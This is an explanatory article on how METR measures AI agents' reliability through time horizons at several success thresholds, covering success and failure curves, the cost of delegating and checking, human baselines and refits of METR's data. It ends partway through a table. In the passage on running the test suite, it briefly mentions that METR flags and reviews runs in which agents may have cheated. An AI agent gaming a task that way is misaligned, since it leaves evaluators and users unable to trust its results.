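# Measuring the reliability of AI agents: time horizons at several success thresholds, failure-rate curves and recovery from error

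## What a time horizon measures

An AI agent is a language model that runs in a loop with tools, so that it can take many steps towards a goal. It can search for information, edit files, run programs and read the results. People give agents jobs that would take a person minutes, hours or days, and how often an agent succeeds depends heavily on the length of the job. Evaluators therefore often summarise an agent's ability by its 50% time horizon, the length of task that it completes half the time.

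The measure comes from METR (Model Evaluation and Threat Research), a non-profit that tests AI systems for dangerous capabilities. In *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks*, Kwa, West and colleagues (2025) ran models released between 2019 and 2025 on 170 tasks, mostly in software and machine learning. GPT-2, from 2019, had a 50% horizon of 2 seconds, while OpenAI's o3, from 2025, had a 50% horizon of about 110 minutes. The researchers credit a 2023 essay by Richard Ngo with the underlying idea of comparing AI with humans by the time a task takes.

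These results describe a model together with its scaffold, the software that supplies the model's tools, memory and instructions. The same model can do better or worse in a different scaffold. In METR's basic scaffold, the model wrote one command, the scaffold ran it and returned the output, and the cycle repeated until the model submitted an answer or used up its budget. OpenAI's o1 seemed to struggle with tools in that scaffold, so METR gave it a more elaborate one. In this version, the model drafted a plan, proposed six possible commands and scored each twice, and the scaffold ran the command with the best average score.

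### Human time as the unit of difficulty

A benchmark score such as "62% of tasks solved" means little to anyone who doesn't know the tasks. Kwa and colleagues add that designers often choose tasks because current models fail at them, and that models then reach the top of each new benchmark faster than they did the last. Such scores can't place GPT-2 and a 2025 model on one scale. The time a task takes a human can, in ordinary units such as minutes or hours. Toby Ord's *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?* (2025) describes this measure as a common currency for very different kinds of work.

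Task length is the time a skilled human needs to complete the task. In METR's collection, picking the shell script out of four file names takes 3 seconds, and looking up a simple fact on Wikipedia takes a minute. Repairing the input files of a molecular simulation takes 9 minutes. Writing a script that converts data between two formats, working out the rules from examples alone, takes 56 minutes. Writing custom GPU code to make a trading simulation run thirty times faster takes 8 hours.

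To measure how long the tasks take people, METR collected over 800 timed attempts, totalling 2,529 hours. Its own staff did the shortest tasks. For the rest, it hired professionals in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, with about five years' experience on average. The length of a task is the geometric mean of the times of the successful attempts, which is less affected by one very slow attempt than the ordinary average is. METR estimated the length of tasks for which it had no usable attempt.

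Two of these choices affect what a horizon means. METR left out the hired professionals' failed attempts, and Kwa and colleagues think this makes the long tasks look shorter than they are. The professionals were also new to the material. On a handful of real issues from one of METR's code repositories, contractors like these took 5 to 18 times as long as the people who maintained the code. So a "two-hour task" is one that takes a new hire or freelancer two hours, and it might take someone who knows the project only twenty minutes.

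The time a task takes people is an imperfect but informative proxy for how hard it is for an AI. Across METR's tasks, the logarithm of human time accounts for about 80% of the variation in the models' average success rate. But Ord points out that some puzzles about space and physical objects are quick for people and hard for AI, while other work is slow for people and easy for AI. In *The latest AI scaling graph*, Gary Marcus praised the care that went into METR's tasks but called the premise flawed, and he thought the study began to go wrong when it rated difficulty by human time.

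The relation between human time and difficulty is uneven, though. In *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, Nguyen and Fithian (2026) re-analysed 228 tasks and 26 AI systems without assuming that difficulty rises steadily with the logarithm of human time. They found that difficulty hardly rose between 2 and 30 minutes, and rose at a nearly even pace elsewhere. Going from a 3-minute horizon to a 30-minute one is therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, though both are tenfold increases. It seems that human time can separate agents whose horizons differ many times over, but that small differences deserve little weight.

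### From success rates to a curve

METR ran each agent about eight times on each task and marked every run as a success or a failure. For tasks with graded scores, it set a pass mark based on human performance. Each task then becomes a point on a chart, with task length on the horizontal axis and the agent's success rate on the vertical axis.

Success rates vary widely among tasks of similar length. METR's page of published measurements, *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, gives the example of a GPT-5 agent with a horizon of about 2 hours 17 minutes. Of the tasks that take a human between 90 minutes and 3 hours, the agent always succeeded on about a third, always failed on another third, and had mixed results on the rest. The 50% success rate at the horizon is an average over tasks of that length, so the agent's chance of success on any one of them may be much higher or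 lower.

Through this cloud METR draws a smooth falling line, the success curve, which gives the probability of success at each task length. Its formula is

S(t) = 1 / (1 + (t/h)^β)

where t is the task length and h and β are two numbers that the fit chooses separately for each agent. Statisticians call this shape log-logistic, because it is the ordinary S-shaped logistic curve drawn against the logarithm of t. Kwa and colleagues write it as σ((log h − log t)·β), with σ(x) = 1/(1 + e^(−x)). With natural logarithms the two expressions are identical, and another base only rescales β. They adapted it from item response theory, the statistics behind standardised exams. An exam board estimates how hard a question is from the answers people give, whereas METR sets the difficulty in advance from human time.

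When t = h, t/h raised to any power is 1, so S = 1/2 and h is the 50% horizon. The horizon is a point on a fitted line, and a model can complete some tasks that are longer than its horizon. For example, o3 has a horizon of 110 minutes but completed several tasks that take people more than four hours. Epoch AI's *METR Time Horizons* is therefore loose in describing a model's figure as based on the longest task that the model can complete.

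The other number, the slope β, determines how fast success falls as tasks get longer. With a large β, the agent almost always succeeds on tasks shorter than h and almost always fails on longer ones. The decline is more gradual when β is small, with some failures even on short tasks and some successes on very long ones. The log-logistic shape is an assumption, and Ord has proposed a different curve, in which an agent has the same risk of failing in every minute of a task.

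### The 80% horizon

Half is only one possible success threshold, the success rate at which one reads a horizon off the curve. METR also publishes 80% horizons. To find one, set S(t) to 0.8. Then 1 + (t/h)^β must equal 1.25, so (t/h)^β = 1/4, and

80% horizon = h × 4^(−1/β)

For any other threshold p, the same steps give h × ((1 − p)/p)^(1/β).

A model's 50% and 80% horizons can be far apart. On METR's original task suite, Claude Opus 4.5, which Anthropic released in November 2025, had a 50% horizon of 4 hours 49 minutes and an 80% horizon of 27 minutes, a ratio of about 10.7. Since 4^(1/β) must equal that ratio, the slope β is ln 4 / ln 10.7, or about 0.6. The same curve gives a success rate of roughly 71% on one-hour tasks. It is flatter than the curves for earlier models, for which Kwa and colleagues found 80% horizons 4 to 6 times shorter than 50% horizons, corresponding to slopes between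 about 0.8 and 1.

These are rough numbers. In a later note for METR, Thomas Kwa, the first-listed author of the 2025 paper, stressed that the 95% confidence interval around the 4 hours 49 minutes ran from 1 hour 49 minutes to 20 hours 25 minutes, and that he had no idea whether the true value was nearer 3.5 hours or 6.5. METR has since enlarged the suite, raising the number of tasks of eight hours or more from 14 to 31 (METR, 2026), and a correction described in March cut recent models' 50% horizons by up to 20% (METR, 2026). Metavert's *METR Benchmarking*, which uses METR's data file from October 2026, lists Opus 4.5 at about 4.9 hours, with an interval of 2.7 to 10.4 hours. Horizons from the old and new suites are not strictly comparable, even for the same model.

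The slope matters because the 50% horizon alone does not determine the 80% one. Take two invented agents, A and B, each with a 50% horizon of 4 hours, and give A a slope of 0.6 and B a slope of 1.2. The formula then predicts these success rates:

| Task length | Agent A (β = 0.6) | Agent B (β = 1.2) |
|---|---|---|
| 15 minutes | 84% | 97% |
| 1 hour | 70% | 84% |
| 4 hours | 50% | 50% |
| 16 hours | 30% | 16% |
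| 64 hours | 16% | 3% |

A's 80% horizon is 24 minutes and B's is 1 hour 16 minutes, but they would tie in a ranking by 50% horizon. B is the better choice for someone with many one-hour jobs, while A is better for getting an occasional success on a job of a week or more.

METR obtains the 80% horizon from a fitted curve defined by only two numbers, so results at one end of the curve move the other end. Kwa points out in a note that an agent that improves only on very long tasks, the ones it completes about 20% of the time, can end up with a shorter 80% horizon, because the curve flattens to fit the new successes. The 80% horizon therefore depends partly on how the agent does on easier tasks and partly on the curve's shape.

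### The failure-rate curve

Subtracting the success curve from one gives the failure-rate curve, the share of attempts that fail at each task length:

F(t) = 1 − S(t) = (t/h)^β / (1 + (t/h)^β)

A failure-rate curve shows the share of attempts that fail. It holds the same information as the success curve, but it is easier to read where success is high. An improvement from 98% to 99% success is barely visible on a success curve, yet it halves the number of failures that somebody has to find and repair.

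For tasks much shorter than h, the denominator is close to 1 and the failure rate is close to (t/h)^β. Giving an agent shorter tasks therefore makes it more reliable, but only slowly if β is low. With β at 0.6, halving the failure rate requires tasks about 3 times shorter, and cutting it to a tenth requires tasks about 46 times shorter. With β at 1.2, the factors are about 1.8 and 7.

### Two common misreadings

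METR published an updated time-horizon chart in November 2026 in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026). Newsroom America, citing MIT Technology Review, reported that people had often misinterpreted the original chart because its measures are complex (*METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks*, 2026).

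A time horizon is expressed in the time people need for tasks, not the time an agent can work on its own. According to METR, agents are typically several times faster than people on the tasks they complete, partly because they often write in one go what a programmer would write, test and revise. An agent can also run all night without having a long horizon. METR counts a thousand separate one-hour maths problems as a one-hour task done a thousand times, because a thousand people could divide them up. A long task in METR's sense is hard to split up, as when someone debugs a complex system in which each repair exposes a new fault.

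An agent with a 10-hour horizon can still fail on many shorter tasks, though the horizon is also misread as meaning that the agent can take over all of them. If the agent's slope is 0.6, about that of Opus 4.5, the formula predicts that it fails on 40% of five-hour tasks and 20% of one-hour tasks. According to Kwa's note, some work where mistakes are damaging and hard to spot is worth automating only at success rates of 98% or more. On this curve, the agent reaches 98% only on tasks of less than a minute. That estimate is not very reliable, because it extrapolates a curve defined by two numbers far beyond the thresholds METR reports. METR publishes no 99% horizon because measuring one would require many more very short tasks, and a few broken tasks could greatly change the result.

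An agent's success depends on the type of task as well as its length. METR's tasks are self-contained, and a program can score them. Kwa and colleagues rated the tasks of a minute or more for 16 kinds of "messiness", such as a changing environment or a resource that the agent can use only once. Each additional kind was associated with a success rate about 8 percentage points lower than task length alone would predict. Horizons also differ by field. Kwa reports that they were 40 to 100 times shorter for work that requires looking at a computer screen than for software. He also argues that doubling the horizon does not double the amount of work that people can hand over, because even if an agent needs human help half as often, it will probably fail in more complicated ways, and each rescue will take longer.

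## Arguments for and against reporting more than one threshold

How often an agent has to succeed before it is worth using depends on what its failures cost. Suppose that a finished task is worth V to the person who hands it over, after subtracting the cost of running the agent, and that a failure nobody notices costs that person L. If the agent succeeds with probability p, the average gain per task is pV − (1 − p)L. This is positive when

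p > L / (V + L)

If a failure costs as much as a success gains, so that L = V, the agent breaks even at a success rate of 50%. If L is 4V it breaks even at 80%, and if L is 99V, at 99%. A script that draws a chart for internal use may belong near the first case. A program that pays invoices could belong near the last, since one wrong payment can cancel the savings from dozens of right ones. (Aviation and nuclear engineering set stricter limits still.)

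So there is no single success rate at which agents become useful, and someone who knows only the 50% horizon can't tell whether an agent is fit for a job where L is large. This is the main argument for publishing horizons at several thresholds.

### What checking does to the required rate

The formula assumes that nobody looks at the output. Now suppose that a reviewer checks every result at a cost of C and catches a share q of the failures, which then do no harm. The average gain becomes pV − (1 − p)(1 − q)L − C, and delegation pays when

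p > ((1 − q)L + C) / (V + (1 − q)L)

With a check that costs a tenth of V, the required success rates are as follows.

| Loss from an unnoticed failure | No check | Reviewer catches 90% of failures | Reviewer catches every failure |
|---|---|---|---|
| V | 50% | 18% | 10% |
| 4V | 80% | 36% | 10% |
| 99V | 99% | 92% | 10% |

If the reviewer catches every failure, L drops out of the calculation and only the cost of the check matters. A reviewer who misses some failures helps much less when failures are very costly. In the bottom row, the reviewer would have to catch more than 99% of failures for an agent that succeeds 50% of the time to break even.

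Kwa's figure of 98% is for this situation. In his note for METR, he applies it to tasks that are both "reliability-critical" (high L) and "poorly verifiable" (low q). Without any check, 98% is the break-even success rate when a failure loses 49 times what a success gains.

There is a little evidence on how long checking takes in practice. Kwa and colleagues had people grade agents' attempts at real issues from METR's own repository. The repository's maintainers took 3.5 minutes per attempt on average and outside contractors took 8, and every issue was quicker to grade than to fix. If an issue would take a maintainer 35 minutes to fix and 3.5 minutes to check, a reviewer who never makes a mistake saves time overall when the agent succeeds more than 10% of the time. For a five-minute issue, the same check would raise that threshold to 70%, though easy issues were usually quicker to grade. Maintainers'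 grades correlated with one another at 88–91%, while contractors' correlated at only 50–60%, so a reviewer who doesn't know the project probably misses more failures. The study covered only five issues, too few to settle much, and the agents ran on models from 2024.

### Marcus's objection to 50%

In May 2026 METR added an early version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview to its chart and noted that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable with its task set at the time. Some commentators worried that the model had "broken" the graph. In *Misplaced panic over AI progress*, Marcus replied that this was true only at a success level of 50%, which he called arbitrary and low. He argued that on the same tasks there was plenty of room left at 80% and more at 95%. In his view, reliability had always been the main problem with generative AI, and a graph based on only 50% success does not address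 it at all.

A reader commenting under the article argued that an agent that completes 16-hour tasks half the time is transformative for a researcher who reviews each result and keeps the good ones, but a disaster for a company that sends the output straight to customers. The commenter put the success rate such a company needs at between 95% and 99.9%, without giving a source. Under the formula, that range corresponds to unnoticed failures that each do 19 to 999 times as much harm as a success does good.

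Marcus is right that an agent's 50% horizon doesn't determine its 95% horizon, but his "at all" goes too far. If the slope stays at 0.6, an agent whose 50% horizon grows from 1 hour to 16 hours goes from 50% to 84% success on one-hour tasks. A second threshold supplies the missing slope, at least if the curve has the assumed shape. METR does publish an 80% horizon, as Marcus acknowledges.

### Why METR chose 50%

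The 50% threshold comes from item response theory, a statistical method for analysing exams that Kwa and colleagues adapted. The theory defines a person's ability as the difficulty at which they have an even chance of answering correctly. The 50% horizon is the same measure, with difficulty expressed as time.

It is also the point on the curve that takes the fewest tasks to locate. Suppose an evaluator has n separate tasks close to the length in question. The standard error of the success rate is √(p(1 − p)/n), and the curve's steepness against the natural logarithm of task length is βp(1 − p). Dividing one by the other gives the standard error of the logarithm of the horizon:

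1 / (β√(n·p(1 − p)))

The product p(1 − p) is 0.25 at a success rate of 50% and 0.0099 at 99%, so the same precision takes about 25 times as many tasks at 99% as at 50%. At 80% it takes only 1.6 times as many, though real 80% figures have further sources of error.

Kwa estimates in a note for METR that measuring a 99% horizon requires about 300 highly diverse tasks in each band of task length. Even that many tasks would give only a rough estimate. An agent that truly succeeds 99% of the time would fail about 3 of the 300, and an evaluator who saw exactly 3 failures could conclude only that the true failure rate was probably between 0.2% and 2.9%. The same agent would pass all 300 tasks about one time in twenty.

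Running fewer tasks more often doesn't solve the problem, because a small set can miss the kind of task the agent fails. Forty tasks run 25 times each make 1,000 runs, but if one task in a hundred is of that kind, a set of forty will contain none of them about two times in three, and the agent will appear perfectly reliable.

Faulty tasks distort results more at high thresholds than at low ones. A test that rejects correct answers, or instructions that omit something essential, will produce failures that have nothing to do with the agent. At 50%, a few such tasks shift the result slightly. But if 2% of the tasks at every length are impossible, a flawless agent scores 98% at every length, so its 99% horizon is zero. Kwa gives this example and concludes that the share of wrong marks has to be far below 1%. METR's *Impact of modelling assumptions on time horizon results* (2026) reports that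 even the existing figures depend more on the analyst's choices as agents come to solve most of the suite.

Some people extend the fitted curve to 99% without collecting new data. On METR's formula, the 99% horizon is the 50% horizon divided by 99^(1/β), where β is the slope of the curve. For an agent with a 50% horizon of 4 hours, the 99% horizon is about two and a half minutes if β is 1. If β is 0.6, the divisor is about 2,100 and the 99% horizon is 7 seconds. Both slopes are within the range that METR's fits have produced. Because the result depends so heavily on the slope, it is very weak evidence of how the agent performs on two-minute tasks, which someone could test directly.

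### Does the trend look the same at every threshold?

The choice of threshold may not matter much for measuring the rate of progress, which was METR's main interest. In the 2025 study, the 50% horizon doubled every 207 days and the 80% horizon every 204 days. METR therefore expects the true horizon at higher success rates to follow a similar trend. Marcus answers that there is no data at 95% or 99%, so nobody knows whether those curves will keep rising.

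The agreement between the 50% and 80% trends is weaker evidence than it looks, because both horizons come from the same two-parameter curve. Their ratio is 4^(1/β), where β is the curve's slope. If the slope shows no trend from one model to the next, the horizons at every threshold must grow at the same rate, including thresholds that nobody has measured. The study found that the slope changed little over the period, but the fit draws mostly on tasks where agents fail fairly often. METR's data can't show whether rare failures on easy tasks are disappearing at the same pace.

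Parallel trends would still put the dates far apart. As Toby Ord works out in *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?*, if the 80% horizon is a quarter of the 50% one, then what agents can do half the time now they can do 80% of the time two doublings later, or in about 14 months. The same reasoning puts 99% nearly four years behind 50% if β is 1, and more than six years behind if β is 0.6. (Both figures assume a doubling every seven months, and a faster trend shortens them in proportion.)

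A forecaster can reasonably start with the earliest of these dates. METR extrapolated to agents that complete month-long tasks (167 working hours), and Kwa and colleagues could not rule out that such a system, even at 50% reliability, would transform society, with a potential for catastrophic harm. An employer who wants to know when to stop checking an agent's work needs a much later date.

### People fail too

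METR's records of its human testers don't support treating 99% as the human standard. The testers succeeded in 236 of 249 attempts (95%) on tasks that take between 1 and 30 seconds, and in 286 of 558 (51%) on the longer tasks. A strict enough threshold makes anyone's horizon very short. Few people type with better than 99.9% accuracy, so a typical typist's 99.9% horizon is a single keystroke, but this hardly matters because typists correct their mistakes.

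Human failure also changes the decision about delegation. Suppose that somebody has to do the task, that a person would succeed with probability r, and that the person's labour costs w more than the agent's. The agent is then the better choice when

p > r − w/(V + L)

Let V be the value of a success and L the loss from a failure. If a person succeeds 95% of the time and costs V/2 more than the agent, the agent must succeed 85% of the time to be worth using instead when L is 4V, and 94.5% of the time when L is 99V. When the loss from a failure is much larger than the value of a success, the agent has to be about as reliable as the person it replaces, however reliable that person is.

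One proposal builds on this by dropping the fixed threshold. It uses METR's records to fit a success curve for people in the same way as for agents, and then finds the task length at which the two curves cross. The agent is more reliable than people on tasks shorter than this and less reliable on longer ones. If h₁ and β₁ are the agent's 50% horizon and slope, and h₂ and β₂ are those of people, the curves cross at the task length t for which

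ln t = (β₁ ln h₁ − β₂ ln h₂) / (β₁ − β₂)

On this fit, METR's human testers have a 50% horizon of 98 minutes and a slope of about 0.56, while GPT-5 has a 50% horizon of 137 minutes and a slope of about 0.84. GPT-5 also has a longer 80% horizon, at about 26 minutes compared with about 8 for the testers, so it beats them at both of METR's usual thresholds. But the testers' fitted success rate falls more slowly as tasks get longer, and it is higher than GPT-5's on tasks longer than 269 minutes.

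The problem is that the formula for the crossing point divides by β₁ − β₂, so the crossing point grows towards infinity as an agent's slope approaches the human one. GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, a later OpenAI model, crosses the human curve at 440 minutes. Claude Opus 4.5, whose slope differs from the human one by two or three hundredths, crosses it at 444 billion minutes, or more than 800,000 years. On tasks that long, both curves predict fewer than one success in 100,000 attempts.

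A modest change to the human data removes the effect. The fitted human curve gives people a 22% chance of completing a 16-hour task. If better-motivated experts had a 50% chance, but did no better on one-minute tasks, the human curve would be flatter and Opus 4.5 would cross it at 35.9 minutes. GPT-5.1-Codex-Max would cross it at 39.4 minutes, so their order would also reverse.

There are good reasons to think METR's human success rates are too low. Kwa and colleagues encouraged testers to give up on tasks they might not finish in a reasonable time, and some gave up on tasks that seemed within their ability. Kwa adds in a note for METR that people often failed for reasons unrelated to the task. METR collected these attempts to find out how long tasks take, and it needed only the successful ones for that. A fair comparison would require telling both experts and agents to keep testing their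 work until they are sure it is right.

Until someone does that, the human-relative horizon can't rank agents. The idea behind it still seems sound, because people's success also falls as tasks get longer. METR's human curve, extended to tasks that take a working month, gives a success rate of about 7%. Even if the true rate is several times higher, an agent that succeeds on fewer than 80% of such tasks might still be doing as well as a person.

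### When a low success rate is enough

Thresholds below 50% matter when someone can rerun an agent and recognise success. In the table above, a perfect reviewer whose check costs a tenth of V breaks even at a 10% success rate. A similar calculation applies to rerunning an agent until it succeeds. If each attempt costs c and succeeds with probability p, the average cost of a success is c/p, so rerunning is worthwhile when p is greater than c/V. At a success rate of 10%, twenty independent attempts produce at least one success 88% of the time.

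Attempts are often cheap. Kwa and colleagues compared the cost of runs with the cost of human work, using the average pay of a mid-level engineer at Google, about $144 an hour. More than 80% of successful runs cost less than a tenth of what the human would have cost. If a run costs exactly a tenth as much, an agent that succeeds 10% of the time breaks even with hiring a person, provided that failed runs cost no more than successful ones and telling them apart takes no effort.

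This matters most for dangerous abilities. An attacker trying to break into a computer system knows at once when an attempt has worked, and may not care if nine others failed. An evaluator who judges that risk by the 50% horizon can underestimate it badly. Under METR's formula, the 10% horizon is the 50% horizon multiplied by 9^(1/β), where β is the slope. Agents A and B, the two invented examples with 50% horizons of 4 hours, have slopes of 0.6 and 1.2, so A's 10% horizon is about 156 hours, nearly a working month, and B's is about 25 hours. A is therefore the greater worry if a patient attacker is using it, even though B is more reliable on short tasks.

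The argument is weaker if a failed attempt can get the attacker caught. If each attempt succeeds with probability p and each failure ends the campaign with probability d, the chance of ever succeeding is p/(p + (1 − p)d). For an agent that succeeds 10% of the time, this is 53% when one failure in ten leads to discovery and 18% when half of them do.

Attempts at the same task are also not independent. The agent failed about a third of the tasks near GPT-5's 50% horizon every time, so retrying those did not help. A 10% success rate could mean a one-in-ten chance on every task, where retrying helps, or certain success on a tenth of the tasks and no chance on the rest. The 10% horizon is the same in both cases, and only repeated runs of each task can distinguish them.

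Success is also not always easy to recognise. Kwa and colleagues found that agents without tests or other clear feedback often could not tell whether their own solution was right. If an attacker or a customer can't tell either, they gain little from a hundred attempts, even if ten are good.

A low success rate is tolerable in machine-learning experiments that researchers can run in isolation with a fixed budget, because most experiments lead nowhere even when people run them, and a few are very valuable. But a research project may also need ten results in a row, each relying on the one before. If an agent gets each result right 80% of the time and nobody catches the errors, the whole chain is right 11% of the time. At 99% per result, the chain is right 90% of the time.

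A 10% horizon is hard to measure because it requires tasks far longer than the agent can usually finish, whereas a 99% horizon requires very many short tasks. Long tasks are expensive to build and time, and realistic ones often need a human grader. The longest tasks in METR's original suite took people about 30 hours, but an agent with a 50% horizon of 16 hours and a slope of 1.2 would have a 10% horizon of about 100 hours.

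## Success and failure curves fitted to benchmark runs

Because METR reads the 50% and 80% horizons off one fitted curve, an error in the data or in the curve's assumed shape affects both figures, though rarely by the same amount and sometimes in opposite directions. METR publishes most of its results and its analysis code, so outsiders have refitted the curves to see how far the horizons move.

### From runs to a curve

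METR's enlarged suite, Time Horizon 1.1 (TH1.1), has 228 tasks. Of these, 66 are very short, and 157 come from HCAST, a collection of software, machine-learning and cybersecurity tasks. The other five come from RE-Bench, a set of machine-learning research problems. The tasks fall into 79 families of one to 20 similar tasks.

About four people typically attempt each task, but according to Nguyen and Fithian, 29% of tasks have no usable human times, so METR relies on an expert's estimate for those.

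METR first tries a new model on a small development set, where staff choose a scaffold and fix failures unrelated to the model's ability. They then start six independent runs of each task in a separate test set (eight was typical for earlier models). Each run limits the time and the amount of text the model may use. Language models and keyword searches flag runs in which the agent may have cheated, and human reviewers check those runs and decide the scores. The process covers about 1,000 runs and usually takes at least one to two weeks.

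Tasks in the same family are similar, so an evaluator learns less from twenty of them than from twenty unrelated tasks. METR therefore gives each task a weight of one divided by the square root of the number of tasks in its family. In a family of 16, each task has a weight of 1/4 and the family has a total weight of 4, so it counts four times as much as a single-task family. If all tasks had equal weight, it would count sixteen times as much.

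For each task, let S be the share of the agent's runs that succeeded, p the success rate that the curve predicts, and w the weight. METR picks the 50% horizon h and the slope β that make this sum over all tasks as large as possible:

Σ w [S ln p + (1 − S) ln(1 − p)]

METR fits each agent's curve separately by maximum likelihood. A failure on a task where the curve predicts 50% success adds ln 0.5, or −0.7, to the log-likelihood. A failure where the curve predicts 99.9% success adds ln 0.001, or −6.9. One failure on a supposedly trivial task therefore counts against the curve about ten times as heavily as one near the 50% horizon.

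METR calculates the 95% confidence interval with a bootstrap, which repeats the fit on many resampled copies of the data. To make each copy, METR draws task families at random from the original list, so that some appear more than once and others not at all. It resamples the tasks in each family and the runs of each task in the same way, then recalculates the weights and fits a new curve. The spread of the resulting horizons gives the interval, which often extends a factor of two in both directions. The interval reflects chance in which tasks are in the suite, but it assumes that the curve's shape and the human times are correct.

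A fitted curve can differ substantially from the failure rates observed in each band of task length. On METR's original suite, Claude Opus 4.5 failed about three-quarters of the tasks that take people 2 to 4 hours, but only about half of those that take 4 to 16 hours. Its fitted curve gives failure rates of roughly 42% and 58% at the middle of those bands, so it greatly underestimates failures in the first band and reverses the observed order of the two. Longer tasks are unlikely to be easier in general, but the suite had so few of them that the particular tasks in a band can easily affect its failure rate more than their length does.

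### Horizons in 2026

The table gives horizons at both thresholds for four agents.

| Agent | Task suite | 50% horizon | 80% horizon |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | Original | 2 h 17 min | about 26 min |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | Original | 4 h 49 min | 27 min |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | TH1.1, after the March 2026 correction | 11 h 59 min | about 1 h 10 min |
| Claude Mythos Preview (early version) | TH1.1 | at least 16 h | 3 h 6 min or about 4 h |

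Sources differ on Mythos Preview's 80% horizon, and the table gives both values. The higher value is about 30% above the lower, a smaller difference than changing the fitted curve can make.

Newsroom America reports that the November 2026 update to METR's chart by Kinniment and colleagues adds tasks that are more open-ended and tasks that take people far longer than those in the original suite. *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026) cites a report by The Information that recent models, including OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, can finish tasks that take a person about a working week. The same report puts the doubling time at roughly 3.6 months. TH1.1 alone could not have supported a one-week figure, because none of its tasks takes longer than about 30 hours.

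The UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests AI models, also used the 80% threshold for the cyber-task time horizon it published in May 2026. Its tasks differ from METR's, so the two organisations' horizons are not directly comparable even at the same threshold.

### Failures on easy tasks

Agents occasionally fail tasks that should be trivial for them, and METR's curve barely accounts for this. To examine the effect, Alexander Barry changed all of Opus 4.6's failures on tasks shorter than 15 minutes into successes in a March 2026 note for METR. This strictly improved the results, yet the 50% horizon fell from 12 hours to 9, while the 80% horizon almost doubled to over 2 hours.

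This happens because the fit penalizes surprising failures heavily. When an agent fails a few easy tasks, a flat curve fits best because it predicts some failures at every task length. Once those failures are removed, a steeper curve fits, and Opus 4.6's slope rises from about 0.6 to more than 0.9. The steeper curve brings the two horizons closer together, here by lowering the 50% horizon and raising the other. The 50% horizon fell substantially only for Opus 4.6, probably because that model was closest to the end of the suite, where there are few long tasks to constrain the curve.

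An error in METR's software had a similar effect. Until 3 March 2026, the fitting procedure included a penalty that grew with β². Statisticians call this regularisation and use it to stop a curve from following noise too closely, but here it made every curve slightly too flat.

A flatter curve can lengthen or shorten the 50% horizon, depending on where the agent's data lie. Suppose a strong agent succeeds on 80% of one-hour tasks, and the suite contains enough of them to fix that point on the curve. Its 50% horizon is then 4^(1/β) hours, which is 4 hours if β is 1 and about 5.7 hours if β is 0.8. For a weak agent that succeeds on 20% of one-hour tasks, the 50% horizon is 4^(−1/β) hours, and the same change in β shortens it from 15 minutes to about 11.

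This matches what METR found when it removed the penalty. Opus 4.6's 50% horizon fell from about 14 hours 30 minutes to 11 hours 59 minutes, while its 80% horizon rose from 1 hour 3 minutes to about 1 hour 10 minutes. Removing the penalty changed the strongest recent models' 50% horizons more than their 80% horizons. Compared with recent models, earlier models changed less at 50% and more at 80%.

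### Other curves for the same runs

Barry also fitted eleven alternatives to METR's curve. One multiplies every predicted success rate by 0.995, so that even the easiest task has some chance of failure and no task is short enough to give a 99.9% horizon. He chose 0.995 in light of research suggesting that people fail trivial tasks once in every 100 to 200 attempts. Another alternative uses a Cauchy curve, which approaches 100% much more slowly than the logistic. A third keeps the logistic shape but minimises the squared difference between predicted and observed success rates. This penalises a failure on a task with a predicted success rate of 99.9% only four times as heavily as a failure on one at 50%, instead of ten times.

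Barry also tried a Weibull curve, from survival analysis, and several methods that assume no formula. The simplest takes the average success rate on all tasks within a factor of two of a given length.

For recent models, reasonable alternative curves lowered the 50% horizon by up to 35% and raised the 80% horizon by up to 100%. The choice of curve therefore matters more at 80%, at least proportionally. The 80% horizon depends on how quickly the curve rises from 50% towards near-certain success, and the candidate curves differ most in that rise.

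Barry tested how well each curve predicts by leaving out one task family at a time, fitting the curve to the remaining tasks, and comparing its predictions with the results on the omitted family. A logistic curve with a single slope shared by all agents predicted best. Nguyen and Fithian repeated the comparison with their own 12 measures of predictive accuracy, and the shared slope did better than METR's separate slopes on 11 of them.

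If all agents have the same slope, each agent's 80% horizon is its 50% horizon divided by the same constant. Ranking agents by their 80% horizons then gives the same order as ranking them by their 50% horizons, and can't distinguish the reliability of two agents with the same 50% horizon. In Barry's shared-slope fit, Opus 4.6 has a 50% horizon of about 8.4 hours and an 80% horizon of 1 hour 36 minutes, so the constant is about 5.

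Agents may still differ in slope. The comparison shows only that estimating a separate slope for each agent from about 230 tasks adds more noise than information. In the table above, the 50% horizon is about 5 times the 80% horizon for GPT-5 and about 11 times for Opus 4.5. Some of that difference may be due to chance in which short tasks each agent failed. Comparing the agents' observed failure rates on a large number of the same short tasks would be a better way to tell whether one is more dependable on short tasks.

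### Errors in the human times

METR fits its curve as if each task's length were known exactly, but the time people take varies a lot. In Barry's analysis, 80% of individual attempts are within about a factor of three of a task's true length, and 80% of expert estimates are within a factor of four. Averaging reduces the error for tasks that several people completed.

These errors lower the 80% horizon. Suppose METR lists a task at 30 minutes that actually takes 3 hours. An agent with a 2-hour horizon will probably fail it, and that failure is counted among the half-hour tasks, where the agent should usually succeed. The opposite mistake adds an easy success to the long tasks, where some successes are expected anyway. The first mistake pulls down the upper part of the curve, and it lowers the 80% horizon more than the second raises it.

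Among the longest tasks, errors in the listed times tend to raise the 50% horizon of the strongest agents. Tasks whose listed times are too high are overrepresented there, because the error itself moves them toward the long end. An agent that completes such a task gets credit for a longer task than the one it did. Barry tested a simple remedy, capping every task at 8 hours, which cut recent models' 50% horizons by 10–15% and had less effect on their 80% horizons.

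He also tried a method called SIMEX (simulation and extrapolation). Nobody can remove the errors from the human times, but it is easy to add more. Barry added random errors of several sizes, made 200 altered data sets for each size, and refitted the curves. He then traced how the horizon changed as the errors grew and followed the trend backwards to the point where there would be none. If b describes how fast the horizon grows with added error, the corrected horizon is

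measured horizon × e^(−b)

For Opus 4.6 on METR's standard curve, e^(−b) is 0.64 at the 50% threshold. The next table shows the results for four curves. The uncorrected values are approximate because they were calculated from the corrected values and METR's rounded percentage changes.

| Curve fitted to Opus 4.6 | 50% horizon | 50%, corrected | 80% horizon | 80%, corrected |
|---|---|---|---|---|
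| METR's logistic | 12.0 h | 7.6 h | 1 h 10 min | 1 h 16 min |
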